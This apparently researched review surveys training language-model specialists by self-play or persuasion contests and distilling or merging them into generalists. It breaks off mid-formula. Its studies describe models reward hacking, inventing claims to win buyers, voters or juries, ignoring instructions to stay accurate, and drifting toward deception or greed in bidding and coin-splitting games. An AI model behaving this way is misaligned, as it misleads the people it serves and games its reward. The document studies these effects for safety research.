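# Distilling and Merging Competitively Trained Specialists into Generalist Models

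## Specialist models, general models and training by competition

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking one token after another. Most developers want to offer a generalist, a single model for all uses. In 2026 many of them stopped training it in one piece. They now train several specialists first and then combine their abilities in the generalist. Each specialist is a copy of the same starting model that reinforcement learning has made strong in one domain, such as mathematics or coding. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, judge that training recipes changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before, and their account centres on this shift.

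A separate line of research trains models by competition, rewarding a model for beating another agent. Competition can teach a model to reason and plan, but it may also teach it to deceive, exploit or cheat. If such a model is one of the specialists, the generalist could learn these behaviors along with the useful skills.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next token well. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical guide by the American AI company Thinking Machines, credits this stage with a model's general capacities, such as language use and broad reasoning. A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

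Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats this training on a smaller, chosen set of prompts, each with a good answer that a person or another model wrote. The model learns to predict the answer token by token, so every token in the answer provides a training signal. But the examples show the steps their writers took, so a model that makes a mistake early in a long answer soon reaches a point that no example covers.

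In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model writes its own answer, a checker scores it, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained this way. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution or ran the model's code on test cases, and the model was free to reason in any way. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the score for a wrong answer doesn't show which step was mistaken. The score also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If the model can get full marks by exploiting a flaw in the grader, training reinforces that behavior, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks.

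### Why developers train domains apart

A developer who wants one model with many skills could train them all with reinforcement learning, either together or in turn. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Xiaomi and Peking University, tested both approaches on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and each domain's specialist scores 1, joint training averaged 0.88 and sequential training 0.78. The sequentially trained model ended with 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following, which it learned first, but only 57% in mathematics. Its mathematical accuracy fell while it was learning software engineering.

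Other groups report similar problems. According to *One Step, One Lead* (2026), domains improve unevenly in joint training, and the whole run can become unstable. In *CARE-RL* (2026), the smaller Qwen3-4B's instruction-following score fell from 38.6 after the first of three training stages to 36.7 after the last, a loss of about a fifth of the first stage's gain. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a model already trained on one domain may learn the next one less well.

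Some researchers see no serious conflict. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a jointly trained model with a mathematics-only one on 30 competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The joint model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that sequential reinforcement learning resists forgetting fairly well, and that problems are likely mostly where two rewards conflict, such as when one stage rewards short answers and another rewards detailed working.

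So interference is real, but its size depends on the domains and the training recipe, and it is probably not the only reason for the change. Convenience is another reason. Ma and colleagues point out that with separate specialists, each team can choose its own rewards and settings, all teams can work at once, and a failed run means restarting only one domain.

### Three ways of combining specialists

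One way to combine specialists is to fine-tune the student, the model that will become the generalist, on answers the specialists write. This is called off-policy distillation. According to Lambert and Timbers, DeepSeek used it with six specialists for its V3.2 model in December 2025.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and a specialist, acting as teacher, computes the probability of each token. Thinking Machines compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) uses several specialists and sends each prompt to the specialist for its domain. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with MOPD. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), MOPD entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement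 learning stage.

Checkpoint merging needs no further training. The developer averages the specialists' weights, or takes each specialist's task vector (its weights minus the weights it started from) and adds the vectors to the starting model. Both methods require the models to share an architecture and, in practice, a common ancestor. This condition is easy to meet. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the teachers in MOPD are usually no bigger than the student, because they are checkpoints of the same base, each trained further in a single domain.

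Both kinds of distillation need a measure of how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions. Write T(x) for the teacher's probability of token x and S(x) for the student's, and sum over all tokens:

forward KL = Σ T(x) · ln( T(x) / S(x) )

reverse KL = Σ S(x) · ln( S(x) / T(x) )

Suppose a model holds a worthless poker hand and only two tokens are possible, "raise" and "fold". Raising here is a bluff.

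| Chance of "raise" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 10%, student 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Teacher 0.1%, student 10% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers lowers forward KL, which is large when the student leaves out something that the teacher does. On-policy distillation usually lowers reverse KL, which is large when the student does something that the teacher hardly ever does. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) explains that reverse KL is averaged over the student's own answers, so it suits training on them.

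Reverse KL pushes a student less strongly than forward KL to copy a teacher's rare bad habits, because a student that almost never raises on a bad hand produces few such raises for the teacher to reinforce. But both measures reach zero only when the student bluffs exactly as often as the teacher, so reverse KL still trains the student towards those habits.

### Training by competition

Poker is also the clearest example of competitive training. Every chip one player wins is a chip another loses, so a model rewarded for winning chips gains at an opponent's expense. When the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the same model, the method is called self-play, which *SPIRAL* (2025) applies to language models on zero-sum games like this. Similarly, in a sales contest, two models pitch to the same buyer, and only the pitch the buyer prefers earns reward. Batu El and James Zou at Stanford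 simulated such a market, along with elections and social media, in work that *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* summarises. Competition can also be used to improve safety, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer and a defender tries not to give one.

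One very common algorithm looks like a contest and is not. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1 and many developers now use for their specialists, has one model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them. Each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − m) / s

where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Say the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. The comparison is relative, but there is no second agent. The answers come from one model, none of them can see or hinder another, and the checker's verdict on each is the same whatever the others contain. There is nobody to deceive. GRPO can of course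 train a poker player too, and then the contest lies in the game that supplies the reward.

### Skill and disposition

The worry about competition concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this distinction. More of a capability always raises the chance of success at a task that requires it. A propensity is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way, and too much or too little of it can hurt performance. In the paper's example, a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate would do worse at persuasion tasks despite its ability. Working out when a bluff will succeed in poker is a capability, whereas a tendency to mislead customers who ask plain questions is a propensity, and a competitive one if it gains something at their expense.

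*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes one way that training by competition could make an agent spiteful. If training selects the agent with the highest score in a group, an agent can succeed by raising its own score or by lowering everyone else's. Harming others then becomes a direct proxy for success, and the agent may come to value it for its own sake. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), competition among AI systems could plausibly favour aggression, dishonesty and spite, as it may have done in human evolution. The report adds that skill and disposition can be hard to separate, since an agent might become deceptive only once it is able to deceive reliably.

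These arguments rest on theory and on an analogy with humans, which can be used to argue that competition produces good traits as well as bad ones. The essay *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* attributes human deceit and hunger for power partly to competition with other humans, but a reader replied that honesty arose in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* leaves open whether the effects of competitive training persist through later fine-tuning, or on tasks unlike those in training.

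An experiment on the generalist could show whether a competitive disposition survives distillation or merging. It has survived if the generalist deceives, exploits or cheats more often than a control model does in settings unlike the original contest. Bluffing at poker would not count as evidence, because it is a normal part of the game. The control should be made the same way as the generalist but without the competitive specialist. Without a control, a tester could easily blame training for what the test itself provokes. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that language models with no competitive training became hostile to each other in debates when the set-up put them under strong competitive pressure.

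However, a control model made without the specialist also lacks its skill, and it will look honest if it cannot deceive well. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues address a similar problem by measuring tendencies on easy tasks, where ability is not the limiting factor. Their measurements on one benchmark predicted behaviour on that benchmark's held-out tasks. Tests for deception could likewise use lies that all the models are able to tell.

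### The confinement argument

Training specialists separately might let developers get the benefits of competition without its side effects. Self-play has produced superhuman game players, and developers would like comparable gains in reasoning. The side effects matter most in a model that deals with the public, so a developer could limit competition to narrow models that customers never use, then transfer their skills to a generalist that never competes. The generalist's reward would not depend on anyone's loss, and nothing in its training would directly favour deceit. This approach would let the developer keep zero-sum games, whereas Macé and colleagues prefer to remove the pressure at its source by replacing those games with tasks that teach the same abilities.

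This goes beyond what developers currently claim for specialists. Ma and colleagues list "risk isolation" among the advantages of separate training, but they mean the risk of a failed run. Their specialists learned mathematics, instruction following and software engineering without competing against opponents.

The weak point is that the narrow models later teach the general one, and during that stage there may be no other source of correction. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers switched off all grading by outside checkers while seven specialists taught the student. In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), closeness to the teacher is the entire training objective. Thinking Machines considers reverse KL hard to game, since a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. But if the teacher cheats, the student scores well by cheating too.

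Even if the competitive specialist teaches only on prompts from its own domain, its influence may not stay within that domain, because all the specialists' teaching changes one shared set of weights. A specialist's influence can also be out of proportion to its share of the prompts. In the Qwen3.5 models that *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) examined, feedback from the instruction-following specialist varied several times more widely than feedback from the mathematics specialist, and it dominated the student's updates. Screening the training data for bad behaviour may not suffice either, because there is evidence of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

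## SPIRAL: language models trained by playing games against themselves

Self-play worked in board games long before anyone tried it on language models. It produced TD-Gammon, a very strong backgammon program, and later AlphaGo. *SPIRAL*, a project by the National University of Singapore, the University of Washington and several other groups, tests whether a language model that learns to win simple games also gets better at mathematics and general reasoning. In the main experiments, the model trains on no mathematics problems or human examples, and its only reward comes from winning, drawing or losing games. This makes *SPIRAL* a very clear case of competitive training.

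### The games and the shared player

SPIRAL trains the model on three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker variant with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players who value wood and gold differently make each other offers. At each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then a move, and the opponent sees only the move. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

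SPIRAL uses one set of weights for both players, and a line in the prompt specifies whether the model is Player 0 or Player 1. As the model improves, so does its opponent. The model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself therefore stayed between 50% and 53% throughout training, while its play against outside opponents kept improving.

If an attacker and a defender are separate models, a developer can keep the defender and delete the attacker. In *SPIRAL*, the two players share weights, so a developer can't delete the player that bluffs and keep the one that sees through the bluff.

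### One hand of Kuhn poker, from deal to update

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. Suppose Player 0 gets the queen and Player 1 the jack. Player 0 checks (passes without betting). Player 1 cannot win if the cards are shown, but it bets a chip anyway.

Player 0 can fold and lose the chip it has already put in. Or it can call by adding another chip, which wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. If p is the chance that the bettor holds the jack, the expected results are:

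fold = −1

call = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Calling is better whenever p is above 1/4. Player 0 guesses that its opponent rarely bluffs, so it folds, and Player 1 takes the pot with the worst card in the deck.

The same arithmetic gives the best rate of bluffing. After a check, Player 1 should always bet a king. If it also bets a jack one time in three, jacks make up a quarter of its bets, and Player 0 does equally well by calling or folding. A player who never bluffs does worse, because the opponent can safely fold to every bet. Rewarding a model for winning at Kuhn poker therefore trains it to bluff, and working out how often to bluff takes reasoning that might also help with mathematics.

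A game can run over several hands, and the reward comes only after the last one. Say Player 1 finishes ahead and gets +1. Before updating the weights, training compares this reward with what Player 1 could expect, since the two seats are rarely equal (moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for example). Role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE) does this by keeping a running average b of past rewards for each seat in each game:

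b ← 0.95 b + 0.05 R

A = R − b

Here R is the new reward and A is the advantage. If Player 1's average is 0.10 and it wins, the average rises to 0.145 and its advantage is 0.855. Player 0's figures are the same with the opposite sign, so its advantage is −0.855. If Player 0 had won, its advantage would have been 1.045, because a win from the weaker seat counts for more.

The update makes every token that Player 1 wrote during the game more likely and every token that Player 0 wrote less likely. This reinforces the bluff, along with any poor play by Player 1 in the same game. The model also becomes a little less willing to fold a queen, which makes future bluffs riskier. Self-play can thus correct a model that bluffs too much, but only down to the best rate for winning, which is one in three in this position.

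Without RAE, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

### How much the games helped

SPIRAL's best-known result comes from training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on Kuhn poker alone for 400 steps. The model's average score across six mathematics benchmarks and two general reasoning benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 41.6%. The training data contained no mathematics, so leaked benchmark questions cannot explain the gain.

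For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same model on 25,000 winning games that the larger Qwen3-32B had played against itself. This version reached 39.7%. The paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 extends the comparison to more models, and its abstract reports gains of up to 10% on four of them. The detailed results cover five, with training on all three games:

| Starting model | Before | SFT on expert games | Self-play |
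|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat SFT every time, and on Qwen3-4B-Base the lead held across three repeated runs. Doubling the number of expert games did not help SFT.

The gains are much larger for the three base models than for the other two, which other developers had already trained to answer questions. Part of a base model's improvement is probably just learning to reason in steps and finish with an answer in the required format. That can't be the whole explanation, though. Training on the same poker game against a fixed opponent teaches the same format, yet it left Qwen3-4B-Base at 33.4% when the opponent was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and at 29.6% when it was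 Mistral Small 3. The model did learn to beat Gemini in 62.5% of games, apparently by exploiting its fixed habits. (Another comparison in the paper is kinder to the Gemini opponent and puts it only 5 points behind self-play in mathematics.)

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to an average of 46.0%, slightly higher than self-play on games did. Adding self-play afterwards raised the average to about 48%. A game-trained specialist might offer a similarly modest gain, roughly two points, to a developer who already has a good mathematics specialist.

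The SFT column shows the effect of fine-tuning on another model's games, which is a form of off-policy distillation. It gave Qwen3-4B-Base more than half as much improvement as self-play did. However, the teacher was a much larger model that had not trained by self-play on these games, so the student may have learned the teacher's general style of reasoning rather than anything specific to competition.

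### Which reasoning carries over

To see what the model had learned from poker, *SPIRAL* used GPT-4.1 to label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematical solutions from different stages of training. By the end of training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. The share with expected-value calculations rose from 15% to 78% for games but only from 12% to 28% for solutions, since fewer mathematical problems call for them. At the end of training, the model spotted patterns more often in mathematics (45%) than in poker (35%).

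These counts show that the habits grew together, but showing that poker caused the growth in mathematics would take a similar count for a model trained without games. The labels are also broad. The paper's example of pattern recognition in poker is spotting that an opponent seems to call too often and considering how to exploit this. Its example under the same label in mathematics is spotting that three consecutive whole numbers always add up to a multiple of three, which doesn't involve taking advantage of anybody.

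Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that a final win or loss cannot pick out the reasoning that transfers. A model may fold because a bet usually means a strong card, or because it has listed the cases and compared their expected values. If both routes lead to a win, both get equal credit, though only the second is any use outside poker. Their remedy is to change the advantage:

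new A = A · φ + 0.2 ψ

GPT-4 reads the game and assigns both scores. The score φ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, while ψ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. A win that relies only on knowledge specific to poker has a φ near 0, and the model learns very little from it.

When Feng and colleagues reran the original method with its public code, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from about 33% to 37.5% across the same eight benchmarks, roughly half the published gain. Their own method reached 43.3%, and its score of 40.8% with φ alone supports the criticism. Some of the benchmarks are tiny (the jump from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024 is three questions), and rewards from GPT-4 may just have taught the model to write in a style that GPT-4 scores highly. Still, the rerun is a good reason to be cautious about the larger published gains.

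Selecting for transferable reasoning does not screen out deception and could increase it. In one reasoning trace, the model considers folding early in order to bluff later, and Feng and colleagues praise this as abstract, long-term strategic thinking. A general method for deciding when lying is advantageous would score well on φ because it works outside poker.

### Adding cooperation

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the partners share one score. Some models learned one game and another learned all three. The team then gave them mathematics and general knowledge questions, first alone and then inside two systems that combine several copies of a model. In one, the copies debate in front of a judge. In the other, called AutoGen, they work together. The average scores were:

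| Training | Alone | Debate | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that cooperative training helps most in the cooperative system. But the models trained on poker and Hanabi tie in that system, so competitive training did not make the poker model worse at cooperating than the Hanabi model. The model trained on a mixture of games did best in both systems.

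This is mildly reassuring, but it tests teamwork rather than goodwill. Copies that work together on a mathematics question share the goal of finding the right answer, and none of them can gain by misleading the others. The paper's finding that "inter-agent misalignment" fell by 11.5% is also about teamwork, because the term refers to failures such as ignoring a partner's input or wandering off the task.

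One reasoning trace from a debate is more ambiguous. The tic-tac-toe player noted that it was on the negative side and should look for another answer and convince the judge. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the model understanding its role. It could also be an early sign of arguing to win regardless of the truth. But the debate assigns each copy a side, so an untrained model might well do the same.

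### Changing the payoff in a negotiation

The tests above compare different games. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, kept the game and changed only the payoff. Two copies of GPT-3.5 divided some books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items were worth to itself. They exchanged messages and then made private proposals, which had to match or both got nothing. If a player's own items were worth X and the other player's Y, its reward was

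R = X + λY

With λ = 1, the players share a goal. With λ = 0, each is rewarded only for its own items, though both still need a deal. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. If a split is worth 6 points to one player and 4 to the other, their rewards are 10 and 10 at λ = 1, 6 and 4 at λ = 0, and 2 and −2 at λ = −1.

After each round of 500 games, the team fine-tuned the model on its better-scoring dialogues. Over up to ten rounds, the average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 under the shared goal and from 0.4 to 5.8 under the mixed one. The models also did much better with human partners. Most of the gain came from following the rules and reaching agreement rather than from better bargaining.

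The team also used GPT-4 to count messages and proposals in which a player lied about its values, asked for items that did not exist or went back on an agreement. These fell from 24% to 4% under the shared goal and from 27% to 6% under the mixed one. Earlier work on the same game had found that self-play increased lying, so the drop is encouraging, but the count lumps lies together with confusion. The untrained GPT-3.5 was very confused and reached a valid deal in only 6.8% of games. A model that just learned to keep track of the hats would look more honest on this measure.

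There is no such count for strict competition, the case that matters most here. Training failed there, and the model learned to propose its opponent's share instead of its own. Two copies with the same habit could still agree, but the model failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with humans. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of successful games to learn from. The *SPIRAL* model raised its win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in Simple Negotiation from 18.8% to 56.3%, so the failure doesn't show that strictly competitive negotiation is unlearnable.

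*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a more worrying result. Language model agents competed in a bidding game and revised their strategies by reflecting on earlier rounds. Left to themselves, they drifted towards deception even when honest strategies could have worked, and the deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than the honest ones. This was not self-play of the kind described above, so it is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a model like the poker player. But it suggests that the fall in false statements in the negotiation game may depend on both sides needing a deal.

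### Tests of honesty and safety

Most of these experiments measured skill. None of the three projects that trained on poker reports a test of whether its model became less honest, less cooperative or less safe in ordinary use:

| Study | Tests after training | Closest thing to a test of disposition |
|---|---|---|
| *SPIRAL* | Unseen games, reasoning benchmarks | Win rate in a game of deception |
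| Feng and colleagues | Unseen games, reasoning and coding benchmarks, human ratings of reasoning | Win rate in the same game |
| Yuan and colleagues | Unseen games, benchmarks alone and in groups | Teamwork on shared problems |
| Liao and colleagues | Negotiation with copies and with humans | False or inconsistent messages during the game |

In the deception game, Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then chooses. The *SPIRAL* model never trained on this game, yet its win rate rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, so competitive training can improve a model at a new game about lying. The win rate combines both roles, so it does not show whether the model got better at telling lies or at catching them. Because the rules allow lying, the result is evidence of skill at the game rather than of a disposition to lie.

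SPIRAL discusses reward hacking as a risk but reports no significant instances. It uses the term for exploiting a bug in the game or winning by a repetitive trick, not for dishonesty outside the game.

A proper test would not be hard to run, because a good control already exists. The same team also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with no opponent, and that model ended up about as capable as the game-trained one. Someone could ask both models questions where a simple lie would help them, and compare how often each lies. El and Zou did look for misbehavior in models trained to win over an audience, but that training did not use games.

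### Competitive training at the large developers

These studies use research models, and those with a published size have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The work comes mainly from universities, with some help from companies such as Li Auto and Sea AI Lab. It continues with *GameSmith* (2026), an attempt to scale up zero-sum self-play with synthesized games.

The clearest accounts from large developers describe single-agent rewards. DeepSeek used no opponent when training R1's reasoning, and Xiaomi used none when training its specialists. DeepSeek's specialists for V3.2 cover domains such as mathematics and programming, where a checker can score one model's answer without comparing it to another's. These examples come from only two companies, so they cannot rule out competitive training elsewhere.

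## Moloch's Bargain: language models trained to win over audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, voters and social media users away from a rival, then counted how often the models misled these audiences. Most of the counts rose. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing good behaviour. The experiment is more informative about honesty than the studies of game-playing models are, because inventing a product's features breaks the rules of selling, while bluffing is allowed in poker. However, it measured misbehaviour only in the tasks that the training had rewarded.

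### How a message wins

El and Zou started with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, the model reads an Amazon description of an electronic product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In another task, it turns a congressional candidate's biography into a campaign statement, and in the third, it turns a news article into a social media post. Each prompt includes an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

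GPT-4o-mini simulates an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* or an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character reads two messages, writes down its thoughts and votes for one of the messages. The message with more votes wins. The audience never sees the source, so it can't check the messages' claims against it.

In training, the same model writes both messages from the same source. Unlike an answer in GRPO, which gets its own score, a message wins only if the audience prefers it to the other, and the audience is the only party the model could deceive.

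### Learning from winners and from comments

The first training method is rejection fine-tuning (RFT). It keeps the winning draft, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and throws the loser away. The model then trains on the winners by ordinary SFT. If a is the source and w the winning draft, the training lowers

RFT loss = −ln P(w | a)

The second method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the two drafts:

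TFB loss = −ln P(w | a) − Σ ln P(tᵢ | a, d₁, d₂)

d₁ and d₂ are the drafts, and tᵢ is the comment from character i. A vote shows only which draft won, but a comment may show which part appealed. Neither formula has a term for accuracy, so a false claim that attracts votes gets the same reinforcement as a true one.

### Success and misbehaviour, task by task

After training on 1,024 sources per task, the models wrote messages for 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and answered yes-or-no questions about it. "Misrepresentation" means a probable unfair or deceptive sales practice, and "disinformation" means any figure not in the source. "Populism" covers phrases like "the system is broken", and "unsafe encouragement" covers promoting dangerous or illegal acts.

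The table gives each model's win rate against its untrained version and the share of its messages that GPT-4o flagged, all in percent:

| | Qwen untrained | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama untrained | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: wins** | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Elections: wins** | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
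| Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Populism | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| **Social media: wins** | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Misbehaviour rose under both training methods in nine of the ten cases (two models, each tested for five kinds of misbehaviour). The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter under text feedback.

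The largest rise is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In one example, the source reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. The numbers for sales pitches are much smaller. Under RFT, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but only from about 9 pitches to 15, with almost no increase in sales.

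The abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs, so its figures don't show the trade-off within any single run. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama trained with RFT, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the RFT run, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in misbehaviour.

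### How solid the increases are

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. Again, the trained models won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose in every run. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose for Qwen under text feedback and fell in the other three runs.

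This second experiment also shows how much the counts vary by chance. The same untrained Llama model put unsupported figures into 7.8% of its posts in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second. Much of the fall in the one exceptional case could therefore be noise, and so could the smaller rises.

Another weakness is that Moloch's Bargain uses the untrained model as its control, so it can't separate the effect of selecting winning drafts from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. A control model fine-tuned on randomly picked drafts would have separated the two.

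In a test with 38 participants and 49 products, people chose the pitches Llama wrote after training with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The persuasive skill thus carried over from simulated buyers to real people, but the test didn't examine whether false claims persuaded them. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might weaken the incentive to mislead.

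### From misleading pitches to a disposition

A model has a competitive disposition only if it also behaves competitively outside the contest. "Moloch's Bargain" tested the models on new products, but the prompt and the advantage of exaggerating were the same as in training. A model might call a watch case "silicone" because it had learned that good pitches mention materials, without having a general tendency to deceive. But the prompts asked for accuracy, so the trained models were disobeying an instruction more often.

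The training was also light. Each run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor and adjusted a small set of added weights, whereas large-scale reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of writing and scoring many times. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to large-scale reinforcement learning. Its model plays the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and must argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays the juror and states its probability of conviction. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability over three rounds.

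After 100 steps of GRPO against a sceptical juror, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.49 before training. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also fabricated more in two tasks it was not trained on, persuading someone to view a house and giving nutrition advice. This is better evidence of a general tendency to fabricate than results for new products in the same sales task, though all these tasks still reward persuasion.

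The models in these trials had no opponent, so a reward for winning over an audience can produce fabrication without any competing agent. A developer who confined only contests between agents to specialist models would miss this source of dishonesty.

Some of the fabrications are probably mistakes rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true according to the evidence. The longer a model had trained, the more often it accepted the same false claims, and it made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial. Training the models to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly reduced their use of misleading or coercive tactics.

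Penalizing such tactics directly worked better. It cut their number by more than half over 200 steps, but also reduced persuasiveness. The same model applied the penalty and counted the tactics afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from learning which tactics that model fails to detect.

### When the conversation changes and the weights do not

Competition can also change a model's answers without any training. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had models play social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly but everyone does worse if all do. In each of five rounds, three copies of a model talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after the game, the player under study answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate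 others).

When one of the other players was told to win by any means, Llama-3.3-70B's score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 25. But Qwen2.5-72B's score fell by 8 points, and gpt-oss-120b's barely changed, while that model became more cooperative on several other traits. The main finding, that models become more anti-social, therefore holds for two of the four models.

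These shifts came from the conversation, which was still part of the model's input when it answered the questions. The model's weights did not change, so a new conversation starts with the original model. Merging those weights into a generalist would pass on nothing from the game. Distillation could pass something on only if the developer trained the generalist on answers the model gave during or after the game.

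The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* likewise revised only their written instructions. Before any revision, when the instructions did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of their single-round bids contained at least one falsehood. Afterwards, 90% to 98% did. The study is better evidence of what competitive situations bring out in existing models than of what competition trains into them.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that training models' weights on social dilemmas made the models greedy. In one of their games, two players divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the roles vary from round to round. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each player averages 50 points a round. If both demand every coin, they split the coins and average only 27.5.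 Models trained against themselves to maximize their own points ended up averaging 27.5.

The models told the truth about who valued the coins more but still demanded all of them. When the opponent was instead a fixed copy of gpt-oss-120b, the trained model sometimes misstated who had the better claim, and the opponent believed it. Whether a model learns to lie may therefore depend on whether its training opponent believes its lies.

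Rewarding both players for their combined points brought the average to 49.9, but these cooperative models earned only 17.5 against greedy ones, which took 50.6. Piche and colleagues had more success with Advantage Alignment, which changes a player's advantage to

new A₁ = A₁ + c · A₂ · H

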